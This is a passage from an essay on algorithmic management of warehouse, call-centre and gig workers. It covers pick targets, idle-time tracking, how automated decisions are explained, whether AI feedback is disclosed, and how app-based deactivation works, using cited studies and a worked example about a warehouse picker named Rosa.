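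A company could skip individual targets and check only whether the day's orders went out. This takes pressure off each person, but colleagues may pressure whoever is slowest, and the company may take longer to notice someone who needs help. If the company wants a target for each worker, the easiest method is to use the average of what people already do.

Rosa's warehouse can illustrate this with invented numbers. At an average pace, nine items in ten are light and take 30 seconds to pick, while the tenth is heavy and takes 90. The average is 36 seconds per item, or 100 items an hour. The ten pickers on Rosa's shift have hourly rates of 83, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 117, and the company sets the target at their average, 100. Rosa picks 100 items an hour. Karl, who is 61, takes a fifth longer than average on each item and picks 83.

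Then the software moves Rosa to an aisle of drinks crates and pet food, where half the items are heavy. The average item there takes 60 seconds, so she picks 60 an hour and scores 60%, although she is working as fast as before. The company can correct this by crediting each item with its standard time:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{standard seconds for the items picked}}{\text{seconds worked}}$$

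In an hour, Rosa picks 30 light items and 30 heavy ones:

$$\frac{30 \times 30 + 30 \times 90}{3600} = 100\%$$

| Picker and aisle | Items per hour | Score without adjustment | Score with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, usual mix | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Rosa, heavy aisle | 60 | 60% | 100% |
| Karl, usual mix | 83 | 83% | 83% |
| Karl, heavy aisle | 50 | 50% | 83% |

The adjustment solves Rosa's problem. It stops the heavy aisle from lowering Karl's score, but he still misses the target because he is slower with every kind of item. The company could give him a lower target, and if he has a disability, the law may require something like this. But he would then have to discuss his health with his employer, and colleagues might resent the exception.

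It would be simpler to stop treating the average as a minimum. If the company set the minimum at 80% of the adjusted score, all ten pickers would meet it and Karl wouldn't have to ask for anything. The company would give up some pressure on the slower half of the shift, but it could still pay a bonus for faster work.

An average also makes a bad minimum because some people will nearly always be below it. Four of the ten pickers are below 100. If Karl and the next slowest picker leave and the company recalculates, the average of the remaining eight rises to 104. Rosa then misses a target she met last month, even though nobody has become faster.

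Breaks can raise the required pace further. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said Amazon counted a fifteen-minute break as working time when it calculated the rate. At Rosa's warehouse, a target of 100 items an hour means 800 in an eight-hour shift. If the company doesn't subtract the break, she has 7.75 hours to pick them and must average about 103 an hour.

One advantage of the unadjusted target is that Rosa can check it by counting. Standard times for thousands of products are much harder to check, and if the company sets one too generously, pickers will compete for that product. But pickers already compete for easy items under a plain count. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees described picking large numbers of chocolate bars to build their rate before turning to bulky things like popcorn machines. The conscientious picker who takes the popcorn machines straight away gets the worst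 score, and one interviewee wanted Amazon to reward people for handling large items.

A target can penalize careful work in a call centre too. A BT worker told Dencik and colleagues about an intelligent older adviser who tended to listen to the customer first and start on the paperwork afterwards. His cases took longer, which counted against him, and his targets gave him no credit for listening. The company eventually managed him out. We have only a colleague's account of this.

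A company can check whether a target demeans people in this way by looking at who misses it. If most of them are over 55, or work in the same aisle, they are probably missing it more because of their age or their aisle than because of a lack of effort.

### Recording the work

Amazon's systems record some work in great detail but don't automatically record the rest. Workers call stowing, picking and packing "direct" roles because each step involves a scan. Restocking a station and clearing away empty crates are "indirect", and somebody has to enter them by hand. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees, who trained new colleagues, had to enter a code for the training herself because otherwise the computer would show her doing nothing all day.

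Recording only how many items each person finished by the end of a shift leaves people alone for most of the day, but it won't show why someone had a bad shift. More detailed records can help workers by proving that a conveyor was down or that someone else put an item on the wrong shelf. They can also protect workers from having to rush. In France, Amazon's scanners flagged an error whenever a worker stowed an item within 1.25 seconds of the previous scan, on the theory that scanning that fast leads to mistakes.

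A company can tell workers what it records or leave them to find out. Several of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees learned by accident or from colleagues that they were being tracked. One began to wonder in his first week how managers knew how many packages he had handled. Some workers will game a measure they understand, as companies may fear. But workers who don't know what is measured can't point out errors in the measure, and finding out that they were watched without their knowledge is humiliating in itself.

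### Idle time and the toilet

A scanner can't detect idleness, so software infers it from missing scans. It measures the gap between each scan and the next and adds up all the gaps that exceed a threshold *T*:

$$\text{idle time} = \sum_{g_i > T} g_i$$

Cheon and Erickson's interviewees thought that the threshold for the length of a gap in American warehouses was between two and five minutes. In Amazon's French warehouses it was ten minutes, according to *Employee monitoring* (2024), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority. A separate indicator covered interruptions of one to ten minutes.

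When a system counts only pauses above a set threshold, a worker's recorded idle time depends on the length of each pause as well as the total. With a ten-minute threshold, a picker who stops five times for nine minutes each, or 45 minutes in total, has no recorded idle time, while a colleague who stops once for eleven minutes has eleven minutes.

Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* explains that at Amazon in France, a worker's idle time appeared as a blue bar on the supervisor's dashboard. Amazon said that idle time typically had one of three causes: a technical fault, a worker who hadn't mastered the task, or excessive unauthorized breaks. This list omits necessary work such as clearing a fallen pallet. A worker with a technical fault or too little training needs help, while one who takes excessive breaks may deserve a warning. The bar looks the same in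 every case. If idle time built up, Amazon sent the worker a letter to discuss whether retraining was necessary.

In the American warehouses, workers had to explain the gap to a manager, who could clear the record or issue a verbal warning. One interviewee said that more than two hours of unexplained time meant immediate dismissal. Another said that when the system wrongly showed him on break for an hour, he was lucky to be on good terms with management. So managers can still show favouritism, which software might be expected to reduce, when they decide whose explanation to believe.

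Requiring warehouse workers to explain every gap of more than ten minutes in their work is demeaning, and it would be even if the process were entirely fair, with managers applying the rule to everyone, nobody ever getting a warning for going to the toilet, and nobody losing a shift because of the rule.

To explain her gap, Rosa has to talk about her body to someone who controls her working hours. An honest answer might reveal a pregnancy or a bowel disease she would rather keep private. The company also presumes that she did something wrong until she offers an excuse, though going to the toilet doesn't need one. Adults usually decide for themselves when to go, and having to account for it puts a worker in the position of a schoolchild. Requiring the same of forty pickers would treat them equally, but it wouldn't make it better for any of them.

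The same rule can also burden some workers more than others. A picker with a bowel disease may have to explain herself every day, while a healthy 25-year-old may almost never have to. This is a separate complaint, though, and a medical exemption would address it only by requiring her to disclose more about her health.

CNIL objected to Amazon's system partly because it could require employees to justify every break or interruption. That objection holds even if managers rarely ask for explanations, because a worker who might have to explain any pause has a reason to hurry back or drink less water.

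Employers can reply that they need to know whether a station is staffed, that a long gap might mean somebody has collapsed, and that a few people do disappear for an hour. France's highest administrative court accepted that Amazon had legitimate reasons to measure idle time. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the court held the indicators lawful and cut the fine from €32 million to €15 million, but confirmed that Amazon had kept the data for too long. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* adds that the court's decision was helped by the ten-minute threshold and by the fact that the idle-time indicator didn't govern workers' statutory breaks.

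A lawful question can still be humiliating, and none of the employer's purposes requires an answer about the toilet. The company needs to know only that the station is empty and roughly for how long. Rosa's handset could have a button marked "personal" that stops the clock, with no follow-up unless her total changes a lot over several weeks. A person could then ask her in private whether she needs anything. Someone would probably abuse the button, but losing some minutes to them seems reasonable if it spares everyone else the questions.

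The tricks workers use to cover bathroom breaks are a good indication of whether they feel free to take them. Cheon and Erickson were told that some pickers opened a menu screen before going to the bathroom, because time on that screen didn't count as time since the last scan. One stower would ask a friend at a nearby station to scan an item for him while he was away. A manager who discovers workers taking such precautions should review the rule before looking for someone to blame.

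Call centres measure adherence, the share of a shift that an adviser spends doing what is scheduled for that time. A BT worker told Dencik and colleagues that starting a break at 10:01 when it was scheduled for 10:00 lowered his adherence. He also mentioned a figure of 96%. If that is the required level, an adviser can deviate from the schedule for 18 minutes in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift.

An allowance of 18 minutes off schedule is less generous than it sounds. An adviser due to take a break from 10:00 to 10:15 is on a call until 10:05, takes her full fifteen minutes and comes back at 10:20. She is counted as off schedule both for the five minutes she worked into her break and for the five minutes she was away after it should have ended, so one long call has used up ten of her 18 minutes. She could protect her score by cutting the customer off or by giving up a third of her break. Some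 systems let a supervisor correct such entries afterwards, but it would be better for the software to move the break automatically when a call overruns, since it has a record of both.

### From the record to a score

Once the system has recorded the work, the company has to decide who sees the numbers, how often, and for what purpose. Some Amazon workstations show workers their rate all day. Workers can notice early that they are falling behind, and some may like having a goal. But one of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees found the constantly changing figure oppressive, particularly since it wasn't very accurate. A weekly figure would vary less by chance and give workers some hours when nobody is scoring them. CNIL thought weekly statistics on each employee were enough for assessment and training.

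League tables rank workers by their scores. Managers at Teleperformance in Greece compiled them from performance data, and one worker told Dencik and colleagues that the constant comparison made people competitive and destroyed any sense of being a team. The person at the bottom can't learn from a ranking whether her work is acceptable, because somebody has to come last even on an excellent team. A ranking that everyone can see also resembles the screen above Rosa's packing line.

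Scores can also change the people who read them. Two of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees who had helped oversee other workers noticed that they were starting to think of colleagues as numbers. One said that when he saw that pickers in a certain aisle were 10% slower, he stopped caring who they were. Amazon seems aware of the danger, since interviewees said it regularly asked workers in surveys whether their manager treated them "more like a number than a person". Asking is sensible, although the answers are presumably turned into scores too.

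The workers whom Dencik and colleagues interviewed mostly blamed managers for how the technology affected them. At BT, one supervisor might ignore a break that ran two minutes over, while another with the same log might insist on every second. Workers said that managers would suddenly start monitoring a particular statistic, sometimes because directors had complained about it. One worker had heard from a contact in HR that managers who wanted to get rid of somebody could always find grounds in the system. This account is second-hand, but the risk exists with any system that records hundreds of small deviations, since almost everyone will have some.

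Managers can also alter the record. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said some managers hid working hours in the system to make their own productivity figures look better. A company that wants a trustworthy score should therefore log every edit and show workers any change to their data.

A company can reduce these problems by limiting what the score is used for. In Schlund and Zitek's experiment, people minded algorithmic analysis of their calls much less when its purpose was to help them improve. But some workers at Teleperformance in Greece received feedback and bonuses based on the same statistics. They were unlikely to take a comment about their tone of voice as friendly advice when it could cost them money. To separate the two, a company would have to keep the data it uses for coaching away from whoever decides on pay.

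### Which of these acts strains workers most

Interviews show how these systems can hurt people but not how often they do. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on living and working conditions, uses a 2024 survey to compare employees who are subject to algorithmic management with those who aren't. Among EU employees, 19% said a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one sets their working hours.

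Employees in all three groups reported higher demands, especially more intense work, and generally more job strain. Eurofound defines job strain as job demands that exceed resources such as autonomy and support. The link with strain was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring and weakest for task allocation.

Eurofound also found that in jobs that are already strained, monitoring went with slightly more exhaustion and work-family conflict, and slightly less engagement, than we would expect from adding the separate effects of monitoring and strain. Task allocation made no difference, and automated scheduling may have helped slightly, perhaps because a predictable rota is a relief in a hard job.

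These results suggest that automating task assignment poses less risk to workers than automating monitoring. But they are associations from a single survey, and employers may choose to monitor jobs that were already exhausting. Cheon and Erickson's interviews also show why assignment and monitoring are difficult to separate, since the scanner that assigns a picker's next item also times her.

Other surveys have found similar patterns. A review by Bowdler (2025) cites data on 27,250 workers across the EU, in which each one-unit increase in the intensity of algorithmic management was associated with a 21% rise in psychosocial risks (features of work, such as time pressure, that can harm mental health) and a 16.5% rise in reported health issues. In a survey of 5,141 workers in Nordic countries, intensive use of algorithmic management was associated with stress levels nearly double those in workplaces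 without it.

The harm doesn't seem inevitable. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) found that some forms of digital monitoring and algorithmic management were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost exclusively in Central and Eastern EU countries. Results in Western Europe were generally neutral. The researchers attribute the difference to labour-market institutions, which would include unions and legal rights to consultation. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because countries differ in many other ways, including the kinds of jobs they have. It fits what call-centre workers told Dencik and colleagues, that it matters who uses the software and how.

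### Asking workers before the system goes in

If institutions shape how algorithmic management affects workers, consulting workers about its design should help. Milanez's OECD paper *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* reports a laboratory experiment that tested this at three German manufacturing firms. Participants used a simulated algorithmic management system whose settings affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works council, the elected body that represents a German firm's employees, then discussed how the system should operate. They agreed on a design that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve workers' jobs.

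This result is encouraging, mainly because it suggests the harshest setting isn't necessarily the most productive. But nobody measured output over months of real work, so the claim that the gains would survive rests on the participants' judgement. German works councils also have legal powers that most workers' representatives elsewhere lack, so managers there have more reason to compromise. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more people, in other sectors and in other countries.

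Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as showing that consultation preserved productivity gains, which is a slightly stronger claim than the design supports. They also argue that consultation isn't enough, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it arrives have no real influence over it. They therefore think collective bargaining should cover both the system's introduction and its design. A firm could object that bargaining slows down every purchase and that workers may block useful tools. The German firms had a simulation, which let people try out a system before anyone had spent much on it or become attached to it.

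Rosa and her colleagues could tell the company which crates are awkward, how long it really takes to clear an aisle and when the scanners tend to fail, all of which it needs to know to set standard times. But an agreement that covers only the installation would soon become outdated. The average can rise from 100 to 104 without the company buying or installing anything, so the agreement would also have to cover changes to the target.

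## Explaining decisions and speaking to workers

A company can explain a rule even to workers who had no part in setting it. The best-known evidence that doing so changes their behaviour comes from a pay cut at a manufacturer of small mechanical parts in the American Midwest. After losing two large contracts, the company avoided layoffs by cutting pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants, while a third kept its normal pay. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, randomly chose which of the two plants would get a full explanation and which a brief one.

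Staff at both plants were told that the company had lost contracts and would cut their pay by 15% for ten weeks. At one plant, the company's president met the staff for about ninety minutes, showed them charts of the firm's cash flow, and told them that the cut would prevent layoffs and applied to everyone there, including the president. The president spent about an hour of the meeting answering questions and expressed regret with every answer. At the other plant, a vice-president met the staff for fifteen minutes, didn't apologize, and offered to answer one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

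Every week, people from headquarters who didn't know the hypothesis worked out how much of each plant's stock had gone missing without a known cause. During the cut, this was 3.7% at the plant with normal pay, 5.7% at the plant with the full explanation and 8.9% at the plant with the brief one. The three plants didn't differ significantly before or after. If we treat 3.7% as the normal level, the full explanation went with a reduction in the extra losses of about three-fifths:

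$$\frac{8.9 - 5.7}{8.9 - 3.7} \approx 0.62$$

Twelve of the 52 workers who heard the brief explanation resigned during the cut, compared with one at the plant where workers heard the full explanation.

The study had only one plant for each explanation, so any other difference between the plants could have caused the result. Missing stock is also an imperfect measure of theft. And because the speeches differed in several ways, we can't tell whether the charts, the regret, the hour of questions or the president's rank mattered most. *Stealing in the Name of Justice* (Greenberg, 1993) later examined the effects of information and personal treatment separately. In that experiment, according to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, students who heard only a curt explanation of their pay were more likely to overpay themselves than students who heard a full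 one.

In a survey of staff at 18 fast-food restaurants, however, *Correlates of Employee Theft* found that perceived procedural justice helped explain how much theft employees saw around them, but interactional justice did not. A kind explanation may do little where people think the procedure itself is unfair.

### What an adequate explanation contains

The vice-president gave a true reason, which is more than many automated messages do. But comparing the two speeches shows that an explanation needs more than a true reason. Both speakers stated the rule and when it would end. Only the president showed the figures behind the decision, said the company had considered alternatives, and stayed to answer for the decision. The vice-president attributed it to the president, who wasn't in the room.

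For a decision about one worker, this suggests five elements:

- The rule, including any threshold. Without it, Rosa can't tell whether the company applied it correctly or treats her colleagues the same way.
- The facts the system used, with times and places, so that she can remember what happened and correct a mistake.
- The circumstances that somebody or something weighed. If the answer is none, the company should admit it.
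- What would change the result, now or next time. In the pay cut this was the arrival of new contracts.
- Who answers for the decision, and how to reach that person.

When a company doesn't explain an algorithm's decisions, workers tend to come up with their own explanations. The People Space's *When the boss is an app* describes a conceptual paper by Sherman, Rousseau and co-authors, who argue that gig workers come to treat an unexplained algorithm as if it had intentions. One ride-hailing driver with eighteen months' experience thought the algorithm was out to get him, while other workers believe that it rewards loyalty. If a company keeps its reasons secret to avoid arguments, workers may therefore still argue with it, about motives that the software doesn't have.

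Consider the polite message that Rosa might have received about her lost overtime: "Hi Rosa, thanks for all your hard work! Your Saturday shift has been reassigned in line with your performance profile." It has none of the five elements. An adequate version could be:

> Rosa, this is an automated message. You are not on the overtime list for Saturday. Overtime goes to pickers with no more than 10 idle minutes in their last five shifts, and you have 14, all on Tuesday between 10:12 and 10:26 in aisle 9. "Idle" means that your handset recorded neither scans nor a personal break. Nobody has checked why. If you were doing other work, or the record is wrong, you can reply here or tell Helen Marsh, the shift manager, by noon on Thursday. We are holding the shift until then. If Helen agrees, we will remove the minutes and give you the shift. Helen is responsible for the overtime rule and is in the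 packing office until three.

The revised version drops the thanks, since it makes little sense to praise Rosa's hard work while taking away a shift for idleness. It replaces "reassigned" with a plain statement that she isn't on the list, and "performance profile" with the threshold and the definition of "idle". The times should be enough to remind her of the pallet.

"Nobody has checked why" is the sentence a company would most like to cut. It is there because it's true and Rosa would otherwise assume that somebody had looked into her fourteen minutes and decided they didn't matter. A manager who finds it embarrassing could have somebody check. Holding the shift until Thursday matters just as much, since a reply can do little once a colleague has the shift.

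The new message is about six times as long as the old one, so it gives the result first for people who stop reading early. A colleague who reads little English would need it in another language. The rule for assigning overtime also affects how much the company can explain. With a fixed threshold, the company can justify the decision from Rosa's own record, but if overtime went to the ten pickers with the least idle time, a full explanation would reveal something about her colleagues' records.

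### A true explanation and a plausible one

Suppose the real reason was that the warehouse cut its Saturday budget from twelve pickers to eight, and the scheduling software dropped the four newest, including Rosa. A language model is then told to explain kindly to each of them why they have no shift. It finds the fourteen idle minutes in Rosa's file and writes her a message about those. Every fact in the message could be correct, and Rosa would probably believe that the idle minutes were why she lost the shift.

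The explanation is still false, because the idle time made no difference. If *f* is the procedure that turns a worker's record into a decision, a true explanation in terms of idle time requires both of these to hold:

$$f(\text{record}) = \text{no shift}, \qquad f(\text{record without the 14 minutes}) = \text{shift}$$

Here, Rosa would still have no shift if the company deleted the fourteen minutes. Sometimes a decision has two reasons, each sufficient by itself. If Rosa was over the idle limit and also among the newest four, removing only one of those facts would not change the decision, and an honest message would have to include both.

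A plausible but false explanation can do more damage than no explanation. Rosa might stop clearing pallets to keep her idle time down, and lose the next Saturday as well. She might also use her one reply to prove that she was working on Tuesday, which has no bearing on the decision.

Greenberg wrote that explanations work only if people perceive them as honest, genuine and not manipulative. We can't tell from the pay-cut study whether they also have to be true, because the explanation the staff received was true. The staff could check part of it, since the company restored their pay after ten weeks as promised. Rosa can rarely check an explanation this way, because she can't see what the scheduler would have done with a different record.

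The safest method is for the software to save the rule, the facts and the result when it makes a decision, and for the language model only to put these into words. This is harder if a language model makes the decision itself. If someone later asks the model for its reasons, it generates new text, which may not match what produced the decision. The company can test the stated reason by removing it and rerunning the decision several times. If the result doesn't reliably change, the company doesn't know why a worker lost a shift, and it probably shouldn't let that system make the decision.

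### Admitting that the supervisor is a machine

Rosa's new message begins by admitting that it is automated. This honesty has a drawback, which Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) measured at a large financial company in Asia in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*. The 265 employees in their experiment were new recruits, about 20 years old on average, who made 100 calls a day to people behind on their loans. Each received a daily email that pointed out mistakes in five of the previous day's calls and suggested better wording.

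Either an AI system or an experienced manager produced the feedback. Regardless of the true source, the company told each employee that it came from the AI or from a manager, so about half of them were told something false. The table gives the average amount each group collected per day over a month, in local currency.

| | Company said "AI" | Company said "manager" |
|---|---|---|
| AI produced the feedback | 11,212 | 11,882 |
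| Manager produced the feedback | 9,994 | 10,489 |

On average, employees collected 12.9% more when the AI produced their feedback and 5.4% less when they believed the feedback came from an AI. Employees who knew their feedback came from the AI still collected about 7% more than those who knew theirs came from a manager. The AI found about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 for the managers, and suggested more corrections for each. Employees who thought they were dealing with an AI trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to one.

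The company falsely told one group of employees that their AI feedback came from a manager, and that group has the highest figure in the table. These employees collected 6% more than those who knew the truth, so a company interested only in the next month's collections might decide to lie. Tong and colleagues instead recommend explaining the AI's purpose and scope to employees.

Apart from being wrong, the lie only works on people who believe it. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, gave 148 people a programming tutorial with feedback from a language model, and told 50 of them that a human teaching assistant had written it. Of these, 23 didn't believe it. They spent less time on the task than people who knew the feedback came from an AI (*d* = 0.70) and wrote simpler code. The 27 who believed it, or weren't sure, spent more time (*d* = 0.61). Weighting the two effects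 by the size of each group gives roughly no benefit at all:

$$0.54 \times 0.61 - 0.46 \times 0.70 \approx 0.01$$

This calculation is rough, because the comparison involving the disbelievers was exploratory and people who saw through the claim may have differed in other ways. The participants were also learners, not employees. But workers have months to notice signs that their "manager" is an AI, such as replies at three in the morning, so the share who disbelieve would presumably grow.

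The call-centre result is also limited because the managers who gave feedback had no say over promotion or dismissal, and the researchers measured money collected rather than whether employees felt respected. Tong and colleagues also found that disclosure did less harm among longer-serving employees, and suggest that firms could give AI feedback to these employees and human feedback to newer ones. But nobody in the experiment had worked at the company for more than seven months.

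*LLM or Human?* (2026) cites thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organizations were trusted less when they disclosed that they had used AI. The effect of disclosure may depend on how much a human contributed. Marót and colleagues ran a vignette experiment that varied only the stated source of a supervisor's feedback. People's willingness to correct their mistakes averaged 6.02 out of 7 when the supervisor had written the feedback personally and 4.43 when the supervisor had sent AI text unchanged. When the supervisor had written it and used AI to polish it, the average was 5.56, which was not significantly different from the fully human version. However, the groups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

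A company should say accurately who did what. It can say "Helen wrote this and used AI to edit it" if that is what happened, but not if Helen only clicked "approve".

### Names, faces and copies of managers

An honest company might still give its AI supervisor a human name and face. *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes people more forgiving. Employees imagined working for a robot manager that had broken its promises about either pay, such as raises and bonuses, or support, such as training and help with personal issues. Some imagined Robo3000, a mechanical-looking machine they could reach only by chat. Others imagined Lily or Noah Adams, a robot with a human appearance, an office on the same floor and normal working hours.

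In the first study, 258 participants rated how fair their own outcome was. In the second, 248 participants read about somewhat different promises and rated how fairly such a manager would treat employees in general. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning fairer.

| Broken promise | Study 1: Robo3000 | Study 1: human-like | Study 2: Robo3000 | Study 2: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
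| Pay | 1.88 | 2.42 | 3.20 | 3.35 |
| Support | 2.38 | 2.21 | 3.40 | 3.62 |

In the first study, people thought it a little less unfair when a manager named Lily or Noah withheld their pay than when one named Robo3000 did. The second study didn't replicate this, but it did find an indirect effect through rigidity, which the researchers measured with a single question about how strictly the manager would follow company rules. People who saw the manager as more rigid expected less fairness. Fousiani and colleagues conclude that companies might consider giving AI managers human-like features, because these make a manager that breaks promises about pay seem less rigid.

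Their figures give only weak support for this advice. For broken promises about pay, the human-like manager scored 5.88 for rigidity and Robo3000 scored 6.13, a small difference. For broken promises about support, the human-like manager scored clearly higher (6.00 against 5.36). Perhaps people expect more understanding from a manager called Lily and are more disappointed when they don't get it. The researchers also asked participants to think of Lily or Noah as a person, which few employers could seriously ask of their workers.

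Even if a name did help, the workers in these stories still didn't get their bonuses. Fousiani and colleagues warn that human-like features may create only an "illusion of fairness" and weaken accountability. A worker who gets a message from Lily Adams may also go looking for her in the packing office. The only human name in an automated message should be that of the person responsible for it.

A manager clone goes further than an invented persona by copying a real manager's voice, appearance and decision-making habits. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed stories about these clones in six workshops. Because the stories were fiction, they show what people hope for and fear, not how clones perform.

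Participants thought clones would derive authority from the real manager. One manager said a clone is still "your leader's clone, not another person who might distort information". Some imagined that workers would tell a clone things they didn't dare tell their boss. One worker had repeatedly had to explain her visa situation to a manager who didn't know the rules and had to report it further up. Participants thought a clone could remember such details and pass them on. But another worker planned to leave the clone talking in the background, as in a video call with the camera and microphone off. Participants also worried about accountability, authenticity and the loss of informal contact, and one manager thought high-stakes situations still required the manager in person.

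The clone borrows Helen's authority, so if it assures Rosa that she'll get her shift back, Rosa can reasonably think that Helen has promised it. The company should either honour the clone's promises or prevent it from making any. Rosa also needs to know whether Helen will see what she tells the clone, because she may be willing to mention an illness to one of them but not the other.

### Sympathy, apology and praise

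The president who expressed regret in the pay-cut study was taking the same 15% cut. A language model that writes "I know how hard this is" loses nothing and, as far as anyone can establish, doesn't know how hard it is. Morris and Maes cite research by Rubin and colleagues, who found that people rated the same sympathetic replies as less empathic when they were labeled as coming from an AI.

An AI system can acknowledge how a decision affects a worker without claiming to feel anything about it. For example, "This is short notice, and you may have been counting on the money" is true whether a person or a system writes it. The acknowledgement is even more useful when it comes with a practical offer, such as first choice of next week's overtime.

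Someone who apologizes not only expresses regret but also admits a fault, takes responsibility and usually tries to put things right. Software can report the fault and the repair: "We counted your fourteen minutes as idle by mistake. We have corrected the record and you have the shift." But if the mistake cost Rosa a day's pay, the apology should come from Helen or someone above her, because software can't take responsibility. If a company lets its agent apologize automatically whenever someone complains, workers will also soon ignore the word "sorry".

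Praise raises a similar difficulty, since it may mean little to a worker who doubts that a machine can have a good opinion of her. The praise can still be specific and have consequences. If the message thanks Rosa for clearing aisle 9 on Tuesday and credits the fourteen minutes as work, she learns that the company knows what she did and counts it. General thanks at the top of every message will probably annoy her, particularly when bad news follows.

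### Who should deliver criticism

Some people may take criticism better from a machine because they don't suspect it of malice. *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments on this. In one, 160 Chinese employees imagined being new recruits and answered a test question about either a sales forecast or a conflict between colleagues. Whatever they wrote, they got feedback from either an AI or a human assessor that they had done worse than 80% of their co-workers. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to improve.

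| Task | Criticism from AI | Criticism from a human |
|---|---|---|
| Sales forecast | 5.71 | 4.60 |
| Conflict between colleagues | 5.63 | 6.13 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that AI criticism motivates people more than human criticism does on measurable tasks, and less on tasks that need judgement. AI criticism had nearly the same effect on both tasks, but human criticism left people much less motivated when it was about a forecast than when it was about how they handled a conflict. Participants may have wondered why a person was judging something that a calculation could settle.

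Marót and colleagues found that participants were much less willing to correct mistakes after AI feedback, which seems to conflict with this. But in their experiment, the participants' own supervisor had used the AI to write their review and sent the text unchanged, so they may have resented the supervisor's lack of effort. An employer could avoid that resentment by having software report a missed target directly, and having Helen write her own opinion when she has one.

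These experiments measured what people said they would do right after reading a verdict or imagining a review. For now, it seems reasonable to let software point out a high error rate in a picker's scans and to have a person raise a complaint about how a worker speaks to colleagues. Workers should also be able to ask for a person in either case, since some would rather hear bad news from someone they know and others would prefer to read it alone.

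### Courtesy without better conditions

All this advice could help a company to treat workers badly with fewer complaints. In Greenberg's study, workers at both plants took the same 15% pay cut. On a scale from 20 to 90, staff who heard the president speak rated the fairness of their pay at 61.2 before the cut and 59.6 during it. At the plant with the brief explanation, the rating fell from 56.9 to 40.2. Greenberg called explanation a very effective and "totally free" way to reduce theft, and an employer could read this as a reason to spend money on speeches instead of wages.

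Language models make the objection stronger. The president had to spend about an hour and a half with the staff, mostly answering questions, to show that the company took the matter seriously. An agent can quickly send forty thousand workers a personal, regretful explanation. If workers then give higher fairness ratings while shifts, pay and targets stay the same, the company has changed only how they feel about their conditions, and may have silenced complaints that would have led it to improve them.

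A true explanation can give people good reason to feel less wronged. The staff who heard the president learned that the pay cut was temporary, applied to everyone at the plant and prevented layoffs. Someone who knows this has less to resent than someone who suspects that the owners are pocketing the money. If the president had invented the lost contracts, the same ratings would have been evidence of successful manipulation, so a rise in fairness ratings is good news only if the explanations behind it are true.

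Polite messages also matter to the workers who receive them. Rosa may have no power to change the overtime rule this year, but she will still read several messages a day from the warehouse's software, and she is better off if they don't insult her in capital letters. It would be odd to keep them rude so that she stays angry enough to demand reform, since workers organizing for better pay don't usually ask for ruder treatment in the meantime.

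The two aims can still compete for managers' attention, because rewriting messages is quicker and more visible than correcting the idle-time rule. When a company introduces better messages, it should therefore publish the number of shifts workers lose to recording errors alongside the fairness ratings. If the ratings improve but the number of lost shifts doesn't, Rosa or her union can point out that only the wording has changed.

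## Warning and dismissing workers

Losing a Saturday shift costs Rosa a day's pay. Dismissal would cost her all her pay, and without her badge she couldn't easily show anybody aisle 9 or find the colleagues who saw her clearing it. Employers therefore usually put steps between a worker's first fault and dismissal, such as a written warning and a few weeks to improve.

Gig platforms often skip these steps. A San Francisco shop run by a language model listed them in its handbook, but the model lost track of the handbook. One worker there was late for 17 of 23 shifts and lost the job after the shop's owners asked the model to look up its own rules.

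### How an app closes an account

Deactivation means closing or suspending a gig worker's account, which ends or interrupts their work. On ride-hailing and delivery apps, the process depends on the cause. A low average rating or a high number of cancelled jobs develops over weeks, so the app can warn the worker and state the threshold for deactivation in advance. When the problem is sudden, such as a passenger's report of drunk driving or a selfie that the software can't match to the profile photo, companies typically suspend the account first and investigate afterwards. The worker may find out when they try to log in, or from a message that cites a breach of the platform's terms without identifying the trip. They can then send a statement or documents, and the company eventually reopens the account or closes it permanently.

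Suspending a driver before investigating is reasonable when the allegation is drunk driving, because the next passenger could be in danger. It is much harder to defend when the driver failed an identity check because of a badly lit selfie. In both cases the driver earns nothing while suspended, so a company that clears a driver after nine days has in effect fined them nine days' earnings, unless it reimburses them.

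Rating thresholds can also be harsher than they look. Suppose an app closes any account with an average below 4.6 out of 5. Three passengers stuck behind an accident each give their driver one star, and everyone else gives five. A new driver with 20 ratings and an experienced one with 500 would then have these averages:

$$\frac{17 \times 5 + 3 \times 1}{20} = 4.40 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{497 \times 5 + 3 \times 1}{500} \approx 4.98$$

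If a platform closes drivers' accounts over low ratings, three passengers can end a new driver's work but barely affect an experienced driver. If the rule applied only after 100 ratings, those three passengers couldn't end anyone's work.

Much of the evidence on what workers are told comes from campaigners. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' group, and the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights organization, surveyed 810 Uber and Lyft drivers in California for *Fired by an App* (2023). About two-thirds had been deactivated, temporarily or permanently, and 30% of those said they had received no explanation. For *The Gig Trap* (2025), Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas. Forty had lost access to an account at some point, and the companies later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing.

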